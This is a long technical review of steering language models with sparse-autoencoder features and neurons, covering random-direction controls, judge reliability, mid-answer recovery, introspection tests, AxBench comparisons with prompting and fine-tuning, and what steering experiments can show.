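| The three features | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

Placeholder text was far more common with the three chosen features than with random directions, so steering strength can't explain the difference. But random directions also did damage. They reduced diversity by a third, and the usual detector flagged their outputs about twice as often as those from the chosen features. The placeholder detector detects the kind of codes that the three features produced, so it is less likely to catch other kinds of damage.

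On Gemma, steering three features together broke 58.3% of answers to unrelated prompts, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. On Llama, negative steering with three features broke 20.8%, compared with 0% for random directions. Steering a single Llama feature at the same size broke 12.5% and gave a diversity ratio about as low as steering all three, so combining features on Llama may have done little more than make the steering stronger.

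One random direction is too few for a control, since it may be unusually harmful or harmless. Too few answers also leave the rate of an effect uncertain. After finding no placeholder text in 240 answers from five random directions, the researchers could conclude only that the true rate was below about 1.6%. With 50 directions and 2,400 answers, the limit fell to 0.54%. Other features from the same dictionary are a stricter control, because later layers may respond more strongly to them than to random vectors.

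### When the judge is another model

Human raters disagree about steered text too, which limits how accurate a model judge can appear. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a test of the AxBench judge in which five people each rated 30 answers. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's.

A language model judge is more reliable for averages than for single answers. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), DeepSeek and GPT-4o gave the main method almost the same overall score, 15.25% and 15.42%. But when they rated each steered answer as better, worse or equal, they agreed on only 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 33% agreement, so they closed roughly 39% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement (κ = 0.393).

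Judges are also least reliable in the middle of the scale, where users often have to choose a strength. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with human raters on text from diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. On a five-point fluency scale, people agreed with 55% of the judge's middle scores but at least 78% of its extreme ones.

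A judge can also report an effect that isn't there because it has been asked to look for it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tried a judge that rated from 0 to 10 how far an answer had recovered from steering. A person who did not know the judge's scores gave an average of 3.3 to the answers it had rated 8 or higher. Some of these answers had never gone off topic, and others were entirely in another language. The researchers dropped this judge from their quantitative results. Before a large sweep, it is worth having someone rate a few dozen answers from across the range without knowing the steering strength or the judge's score.

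### Models that recover mid-answer

A steered model sometimes starts off topic, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to the question while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues studied this in five models, using 38 "explain how" prompts and features unrelated to them. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while steering it towards body positions, the model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then restarted. The judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

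Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the five models restarted in a total of 7,892 answers. Llama 3.3 70B was the largest, but the models also differed in training and design, so size may not explain the difference.

The steering strength had a large effect on the restart rate. McKenzie and colleagues set it separately for each feature, so that the first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. When they used the same strengths for all features, the restart rate peaked at 2.7% instead of 7.4%, because some features then barely affected the answer and others produced gibberish. Restarts were most common just below the 30-point threshold, where the text was off topic but still coherent.

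The model can recover without detecting the steering itself. When the researchers had the unsteered model continue the off-topic openings, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases on the same prompts, and about half of its restarts succeeded. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes recovery harder.

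How the model then stays on topic is less clear. With steering on, answers scored 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after a natural restart. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or some process inside the model might counteract the steering. Zeroing 26 features associated with restarts reduced the restart rate by a quarter, while zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery.

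Because a model can recover from steering partway through an answer, a single score for the whole answer can hide a strong effect at the beginning. Scoring the first and last parts separately would reveal it. The instructions also need to stay the same across strengths, since they can change how often the model restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues told the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7%.

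### Asking the model whether it is being steered

Other researchers add a concept's vector and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models sometimes name the concept correctly, mostly at medium strengths. At high strengths, the concept dominates the answer. Sometimes the model says it notices nothing, mentions the concept, and only then reports an injected thought, which it may have inferred from its own words.

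When a steered model is asked whether it detects an injected concept, a "yes" is weak evidence that it does unless the model still answers "no" when it should. In the small models tested in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), steering made "yes" more likely regardless of the injected concept, which fully explained the apparent detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found stronger evidence in other open models, which detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives. A simple push towards "yes" did not explain those results. But the models in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) could not reliably distinguish a change to their activity from something odd in the prompt, so they may detect that something is unusual without detecting the steering itself.

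The prompt can also affect how well a model detects steering. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Including a document in the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised the model's sensitivity to the injected concepts from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. A user who asks a model about steering should therefore include runs without steering and unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

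### Signs of failure

| Sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The style score stays high while facts go wrong | The strength is too high for factual answers, or the judge is not checking facts |
| The concept score rises, then falls as the text breaks down | Too much steering, not a second effect |
| The concept score rises, then falls while the text stays varied | The feature has a second effect that its label misses |
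| The loop detector finds nothing, but diversity drops sharply | The model is recycling phrases |
| Random directions of the same size have the same effect | The effect comes from the size of the push |
| Unrelated prompts change as much as target prompts | The strength is too high, or the feature is broader than its label |
| Benchmark accuracy falls below the level of guessing | Many answers are missing or unreadable |
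| The effect disappears on held-out prompts | The chosen strength looked good by luck, or suits only the first prompts |
| Several features together do more than one at the same coefficient | The combined push may simply be larger |
| Two judges agree on averages but not on single answers | The scores can compare settings but not classify individual answers |
| The answer starts off topic, then restarts | The model is recovering, and one overall score will hide it |
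| The model says "yes" to any question about being steered | A general shift towards "yes", not detection |

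## How feature steering compares with other ways of changing behaviour

In AxBench, the main direct comparison of these methods, asking a model to mention a concept worked far better than steering it with a feature. Later work improved the scores for features by choosing and labelling them more carefully, but prompting still scored higher. Features are most useful when nobody has named the concept in advance, because a feature dictionary provides directions without labelled examples.

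### The rival methods

Prompting puts an instruction in the model's input and does not directly edit the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on examples of the desired behaviour. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a light form of fine-tuning, keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank-4 correction requires training 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

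Like feature steering, the other methods add a vector to the model's activity, but they get the vector from a different source. A difference vector, called a contrastive vector earlier, is the difference between the model's average activity with the concept and without it.

A supervised concept vector comes from training on labelled examples. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced together with AxBench, gives each token i a detection score aᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ · w). It then adds w to every token, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores in the text:

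xᵢ′ = xᵢ + (1/k)(sum of the k highest scores) w

Training adjusts the vector w to make example replies about the concept more likely, and penalises the scores outside the top k. The same vector therefore has to detect the concept and make the model write about it.

Steering with single neurons requires no additional training. A neuron with activation a adds a·v to the residual stream, where v is the vector of its output weights. Raising the activation by δ adds a further δ·v, which has the same form as adding a multiple of a decoder direction.

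### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu and colleagues compared twelve ways of steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from the Neuronpedia labels of Gemma Scope features. The supervised methods learned from 72 replies containing each concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary replies written by the Gemma model.

With each steering method, the model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Five instructions were used to choose the strength for that concept, and the other five to calculate the score. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini first wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept even where it seemed out of place.

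The judge's three ratings, for concept, fluency and instruction-following, are each 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. For ratings of 2, 2 and 1 it is

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, helpful reply that never mentions the concept gets nothing, and so does gibberish about the concept. Low averages can therefore hide some good replies. A method would average 0.165 if 11% of its replies scored 1.5 and all the others scored 0.

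| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference vector | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
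| Feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Feature, chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.072 | 0.001 |

LoReFT is a fine-tuning method that learns to edit the model's activations instead of its weights. PCA uses the main direction in which activations vary among texts that contain the concept, and LAT uses the main direction among the differences in activations between random pairs of texts. The supervised steering vector is trained only to make the example replies more likely. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts because it requires so much compute.

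Prompting gained most from the larger model, rising from about 0.71 to 1.07, while ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The difference vector had a higher average score than features, but it won only 58.7% of comparisons on individual concepts, counting ties as half, whereas prompting won 94.5%.

Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. ReFT-r1 had the best trade-off, with the highest concept rating for any given instruction rating.

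AxBench also tested how well each method recognises a concept in text. The score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference vectors scored 0.942, while features chosen by their labels scored only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to choose a feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, so many labels had evidently pointed to the wrong feature for detection. However, the features chosen from examples did not steer the model any better, as the table's two feature rows show.

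Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result. Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A feature can then fail the test because its label describes the wrong concept.

### Better labels close part of the gap

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied using labels that people had written for another purpose. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They ran the posts through Gemma 2 9B and looked for features whose activity matched a tag.

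For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, the feature counted as predicting the tag. They scored the match with a version of F1, a standard measure that combines how many tagged posts the feature finds with how many of its predictions are right:

F = 2TP / (2TP + c·FP + FN), where c = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature finds, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts it picks out by mistake. π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. For a tag on 100 of 10,000 posts, c is about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a miss. A feature that finds 60 of the tagged posts and has 5 false positives scores 0.57, compared with 0.73 on ordinary F1.

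This weighting worked much better than treating both errors equally. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect this is because users often tag only a post's main topic. A heavy penalty on false alarms favours high thresholds, which filter out passing mentions. Jørgensen and Hansen then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

Each pair was tested on 20 instructions at 20 strengths. On several forums, feature steering scored about the same as AxBench's LoRA result. It still scored below prompting.

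The matching scores for feature steering and LoRA are not directly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while feature steering was tested on Stack Exchange tags. The tags are simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them. The test also excluded topics without a well-matched feature, whereas AxBench required a direction for all 500 concepts. For a user who needs one particular concept, feature steering will probably work less well than these scores suggest.

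The result may also depend on the model. Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope dictionaries.

### What explains the improvement

Setting the strength separately for each feature probably explains little of the difference in results. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. However, the reply used more answers to choose the strength. In each round, it used 15 answers per strength for choosing and the other five for scoring, while AxBench used five for each.

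A control in the reply also suggests that steering strength is not the main explanation for the difference from AxBench's results. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels in the new setup, and the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. They did not vary the strength procedure alone, so its exact contribution is unknown, but it cannot have been enough to make badly labelled features score well.

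Labels and the choice of features matter more. The features the tags selected steered better than random ones even under their old Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from finding better features. New labels then described the features' effects more accurately. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, as did changing the number of active features per token.

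Choosing features by how well they detect a concept worked here, although it had not improved steering in AxBench. The difference may be that AxBench used the best detector for each fixed concept, even if the match was poor, while the reply kept only the strongest matches across a whole forum. The tags may also describe broader topics, which are easier to work into the model's response than a label about particular tokens.

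Steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, so its remaining shortfall in the overall score must come mainly from fluency and following instructions.

Two replies from the test show the difference. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model, steered with an alcohol feature, answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this reply 1.5. When asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model, steered with a China feature, described Beijing. The judge gave that reply full marks for the concept but 0 overall because it ignored the question.

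Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage", which makes it less useful in a finished product. They also consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, since developers train models to follow instructions. In research, they think steering is mainly useful for testing whether a label describes what a feature does.

The judge's scoring may explain some of the gap. When steered with a Spain feature, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some replies more generously than the judge did, but the trial showed no clear bias towards one method.

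### What labelled examples add

Difference vectors do not always beat features. In a small comparison from 2024, Templeton and colleagues built difference vectors from a few examples for each of seven concepts. The vectors matched the features' effects for two concepts but not for the other five. Seven cases are too few to rank the methods in general, and AxBench's vectors had the advantage of being averaged over more examples, with 72 texts that contained the concept and 72 that did not.

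ReFT-r1, which trains on the examples, scored more than twice as high as difference vectors, which average the same examples. The comparison with linear probes suggests that ReFT-r1 does better because it trains on the replies that its vector produces, as well as on detecting the concept. A probe learns only to detect the concept, and it steers worse than a feature even though its detection is almost perfect (0.940) and about as good as ReFT-r1's.

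Wu and colleagues put the cost of the examples at about 0.8 cents per concept, or roughly $130 for a dictionary of 16,000 concepts. They built supervised dictionaries of about that size and mapped one of them with UMAP. The vectors grouped by genre and then by topic, with one cluster for error handling in code. We can learn less about the model from such a map than from a map of decoder directions, because each vector came from texts written to fit a label. Similar labels lead to similar texts and probably to similar vectors.

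Steering vectors for new concepts can sometimes be made without new examples. Wu and colleagues trained a language model to turn a written description directly into a ReFT-r1 vector. At layer 20, its vectors for unseen concepts scored 0.42 on the smaller Gemma model and 0.47 on the larger one. These scores were lower than those of vectors trained on examples (0.51 and 0.63) but higher than those of difference vectors (0.18 and 0.32). Wu and colleagues also used a linear formula to translate vectors from the smaller model to the larger one, where they scored 0.54.

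Researchers can also use labels to train the autoencoder. Guided autoencoders, introduced in 2025, train on labelled concepts so that chosen features correspond to them. Users then don't have to search for a suitable feature, but only when the concept they want is one of those labelled.

### Whether neurons are clean enough to use directly

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of the sampled features had no closely matching neuron. If single neurons turned out to be interpretable, users could steer with them without needing a sparse autoencoder.

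In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main job. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had earlier helped to establish the opposite view. Many modern neurons can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign is called a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

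The best-known example of a mixed neuron comes from the image classifier InceptionV1, where one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face, which fits this explanation.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected an arbitrary mixture.

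Goodfire gave its methods in a companion paper the next month. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons. They ran three kinds of test:

1. They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations to zero in each forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, so most of the work depends on the strongest activations.
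2. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
3. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. From a description, a judge model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy.

In a harder test of the descriptions, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron, which is better evidence than the 95% result because random texts are easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that combine unrelated functions.

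### Objections to the neuron results

The most basic objection is to Cammarata's definition of one job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the chosen thresholds, including how many weak activations to count. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him.

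It is also hard to say how much has changed since 2023, when a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The newsletter thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL, for which Hindustan Times gives Cammarata's new figure as about 70% of 500 random neurons. Sampling error could shift that figure by about four percentage points, so the definition of a single meaning is the larger source of uncertainty.

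The finding that few activations matter may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a larger number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, which is still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so there are more to read even if each one is readable.

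Other critics doubt that being able to interpret a model's parts is enough to understand the whole model. Nanda worries that nobody could guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless might combine with others to contribute to a harmful plan. In Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts, one of AxBench's creators, calls the essay little more than a hunch, though the companion paper had not yet appeared. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work.

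The older results on features are compatible with individual neurons being interpretable. Several neurons with clear but different functions could together represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and then no single one would correlate strongly with the bridge feature. The 82% figure shows that a dictionary contains directions that no single neuron closely matches, but not that the neurons are meaningless.

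### Steering with neurons

For steering, a neuron's output matters more than the texts that activate it, and the same is true of features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the answer is either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

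That should make a single neuron fairly precise to steer with, but it may be too weak. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Small groups can be enough for some tasks. For example, when a model has to name the capital of the state containing a given city, a small set of neurons represents the step from city to state, and steering them changes the answer.

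Pushing one neuron can still have striking effects. The Neuron Persona Library, on the website Neuron Personas, records how a language model answered "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 MLP neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time.

| Reply | Number | Share of 884,736 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to be someone or something other than an AI | 34,220 | 3.9% |
| Off topic | 35,074 | 4.0% |
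| Still an assistant, but changed and rated very strange | 8,827 | 1.0% |

The other 91% were normal, incoherent or changed in less strange ways. A sweep like this finds neurons by their effect on the model's answer, so it avoids picking neurons that detect a concept well but do not steer the model. A user could run the same sweep on a dictionary of features.

The library has only one reply per setting, so it is best used as a list of candidates. A neuron that makes the model reply as a pirate might do so only for this question, or it might be one of many directions that disrupt the model's identity when pushed hard enough. Repeating the push on other questions, and comparing it with pushes of the same size in random directions, would distinguish these cases.

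Hyperdimensional, another newsletter, quotes Cammarata describing neurons as more like control flow than nouns, because they let some information through and block the rest. If this is right, steering a neuron could change how the model processes a topic without making it mention the topic. AxBench's concept rating would not detect such an effect, and AxBench did not include single neurons.

### When to use each method

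Prompting is the first method to try when the aim is only to change a model's answers. It had the highest average score in AxBench, needs no access to the model's internals and does little harm to fluency. It is less suitable when the prompt itself would confound an experiment, such as one testing how a concept affects answers when nobody has mentioned it.

Fine-tuning suits a behaviour that should persist without an instruction in every prompt, provided there are good examples of it. LoRA reduces the compute and memory needed for training. Each new behaviour needs another round of training, and its strength is harder to adjust afterwards than with a steering vector.

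If the concept is known and the steering strength must be adjustable, a supervised vector such as ReFT-r1 is better than a feature. A difference vector is quicker to make and is a useful baseline for both. If a feature steers no better than a difference vector built from the same examples, the dictionary has not improved the steering.

Feature steering is the better choice when the concept is not known in advance. A user can browse a map, find a distinction that nobody had thought to label, and test it by steering without first writing examples. The same dictionary also shows which other features respond. If a model has no published dictionary, a user can explore its neurons in a similar way. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so using them introduces no reconstruction error. A concept spread over many neurons may still be easier to steer with a single feature.

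## What a steering experiment proves about a model

A successful steering experiment shows that changing a feature can change what a model does. Researchers usually also want to know whether the model relies on that feature when nobody is steering it. This is harder to show, and a steering experiment doesn't show it, although a striking demonstration can seem to.

### Detection, influence and normal use

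Calling something "the model's feature for code errors" can involve three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The feature is active when the concept is present | Texts with the concept, and close counterexamples without it |
| Influence | Changing the feature changes behaviour in line with the concept | Steering, compared with random directions of the same size |
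| Normal use | The model relies on the feature in this way without steering | Removing or swapping the feature where it is naturally active, with control prompts where it should not matter |

None of these claims follows from another. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function. A vector can also change the model's output even if the model doesn't normally use it. For example, researchers could build a vector from the output weights for "bridge" and add it to the residual stream, which carries whatever is added to it through to the last layer. The model would then write about bridges, even if no ordinary text ever produced that vector.

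*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests dictionaries on problems whose true features are known. Even when the learned directions matched the true features with a precision of 1.00, the match was only a correlation, so the effect of changing them needed a separate test. That test can fail for trivial reasons, so a result of "no influence" needs checking too. In one check, a learned direction pointed almost opposite to its true feature, so steering pushed the wrong way. A later step replaced negative values with zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

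### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function for adding two numbers. They varied the example to find out what the feature detected. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. Nor was it a general typo detector, since it was inactive on "rihgt" in a set of walking directions. It also responded to division by zero, array overflows and false assertions such as 1 == 2. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though probably not all of them.

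None of this shows that the feature influences the model, so the researchers then steered with it. With the feature clamped to 3 times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet responded to correct code by inventing an error message saying that Python could not add two integers. With the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model read the misspelt code and predicted the output 3, which the code would have produced without the bug. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling.

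The output 3 has a fairly simple alternative explanation. If the negative clamp merely made error messages less likely, the next most likely output might well be the sum. The rewritten function is harder to explain this way, because suppressing error messages would not obviously lead the model to define the function again. But Templeton and colleagues say this behaviour was sensitive to the details of the prompt. The experiments are good evidence that the feature detects errors and influences the output, but weaker evidence of how the model normally uses it, because a clamp at −5 times the maximum does much more than switch the feature off.

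### The addition feature

Another feature was active on the names of functions that perform addition. It was active on "bar" when "bar" was defined as adding two numbers, but not when it was defined as multiplying them. The same was true when "bar" called a second function that did the adding or multiplying. A feature that merely detected a nearby plus sign would not have made this distinction.

Templeton and colleagues then asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Without steering, it answered 2. With the addition feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

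Getting the right total under the clamp is more persuasive evidence than getting repeated mentions of a bridge. Making words about the Golden Gate Bridge more likely is enough to produce text about the bridge, whatever the feature normally does. If the clamp only made words such as "plus" and "sum" more likely, the model might talk about addition, but that alone would not produce the right total. The clamp seems to have changed which operation the model applied to the numbers in the prompt.

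Still, the model could have answered 3 because it comes next after 1 and 2. A stronger test would use several pairs of larger numbers, such as 14 and 23, because the model would be much less likely to answer 37 by coincidence. There is also some evidence that the model uses this feature without steering. When the model had to run code containing an addition function, the feature was among the ten with the highest attribution, an estimate of each feature's contribution to the output.

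### Removing a feature at its natural strength

Ablation tests whether the model normally uses a feature more directly than clamping does, because it removes only what the feature was already contributing. In the earlier worked example, ablation moved the residual stream by 2 units, while a clamp at five times the feature's maximum moved it by 38.

Templeton and colleagues used ablation on a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". They measured how much each feature favoured "sad" over "happy" as the next word. Two features had the largest effects:

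- One responds to people expressing a need to be alone. It was active from the word "alone" onwards.
- The other responds to sadness, crying and grief. It was active on "John feels", before the model had written anything about sadness.

The second feature suggests that the model had begun to infer John's mood by its middle layer. Since the first feature also affected the answer, later layers probably still used the statement itself.

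A control question makes this evidence stronger. In the earlier example, which asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, ablating the California feature had a large effect on the answer "Sacramento". When the researchers asked for his team's biggest rival instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects on the answer "Boston", but the features for California and Los Angeles did not. The model seems to use the California feature when the question requires the state, rather than whenever the prompt mentions Bryant.

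These are only a few prompts. On some others, the features with the largest effects mostly represented the input or the output, with no informative step in between. Templeton and colleagues suspect that on those prompts the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer.

### Weak activations

To measure how well labels fit weaker activations, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features. The scale ran from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for text that the label cleanly identifies. Strong activations closely matched the labels, but ratings fell as activations weakened.

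Critics objected in 2024 that, by this same rating, the median text activating the Golden Gate Bridge feature was irrelevant to the bridge. If so, the label describes the feature's strongest activations rather than its usual ones.

The main reply is that strong activations have the most effect on the model. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 95 tokens and 20 on another 5, and its label fits only those 5. The label fits 5% of the tokens, but those tokens account for 51% of the total activation (100 out of 195). Templeton and colleagues also found that setting weak activations to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

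In this example, however, the label doesn't explain almost half of the feature's total activity. That activity is weak, so steering at ten times the maximum cannot explain it. Researchers could instead remove only the weak activations and see which predictions change. A weak activation might reflect uncertainty about whether the concept is present, in which case the label is right, or it might have a different role that the strongest examples do not show.

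### Unnatural strengths and missing effects

Clamping usually sets a feature to values outside its normal range. Later layers did not learn to process such values, so they may respond differently than they would to the feature's normal activity. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of features behind an assistant's personas, therefore analyses the direction and consistency of an effect but not how it grows with strength. It also requires the effect to appear both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1. This reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result of sampling for an effect of steering, but the effect may still exist only at unnatural strengths.

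Steering a feature in both directions can reveal effects that are not apparent from its label. In the study, some narrative features brought out the Assistant persona when steered negatively. The steering grids also showed that a feature can have different effects at different strengths in the same direction.

*Many Are My Names* warns that ablating a single feature, by contrast, understates its role. If several features carry the same information, removing one may change little because the others remain. Removing related features together can reveal a shared role, but it makes it harder to tell what each one contributes.

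Steering can exaggerate a feature's role and ablation can miss it, so agreement between them is more convincing than either result alone. If only steering has an effect, the feature can influence the model, but it remains uncertain how the model normally uses it.

### Coffee and coffins

Most demonstrations use examples that researchers picked because they worked. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested Anthropic's claims on Llama 3.1 8B, using Llama Scope dictionaries with about 32,000 features per layer.

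The first experiments reproduced the basic results. A coffee feature in layer 18 was active on texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Steering with it at a strength of 2 changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and steering at −2 removed coffee from a description of a Swedish breakfast. Features for sadness, lists and hypothetical statements also behaved as their labels suggested, but other features did not.

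| Feature label | What happened |
|---|---|
| References to coffee | Active on "coffin"; at −20, the model wrote "casket" instead |
| Morocco and related concepts | Active on "morsel" and "morals" |
| Climate change and its impacts | Active on 96.67% of all tokens |
| Tennis | Favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer at 1, then to tennis at 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | Favourite drink was coffee at 5 but tea at 6; grammar began to fail at 8 |
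| Pigeons and airborne topics | Example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. For each of the five coffee-related features in layer 18, the researchers wrote ten terms to match its label. The intended feature scored highest on only two of the five lists.

These failures do not all have the same cause. The "coffin" feature has the wrong label, but its activity matches its effect on the output, since both involve the letters "coff". A user who tested it only on questions about drinks might never notice that the label is wrong.

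The tennis result is weaker evidence of a problem than the robin result, which held at three strengths. Each setting produced only one text, at a temperature of 0.5, where chance can affect the choice of sport. The steering was also weak if the feature's direction has length 1, because a strength of 1 would then be only about 6% of the typical activity length that Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment implies for that part of the model. The switch to soccer may therefore have little to do with the feature.

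Some of the failures may also be specific to this model and its dictionaries, since Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 successfully but could not get good results with Llama Scope either. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their failures by hand, so we can't tell from these examples how common such failures are. The examples are still evidence that a plausible label is not enough to predict how a feature will behave.

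Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety research should focus less on what a feature represents and more on what changing it does. They compare this to approving a drug, which requires reliable evidence of its effects but not a complete account of how it works. That standard is reasonable for using steering as a tool, but meeting it would not show whether a feature is part of the model's ordinary reasoning, a question they leave open.

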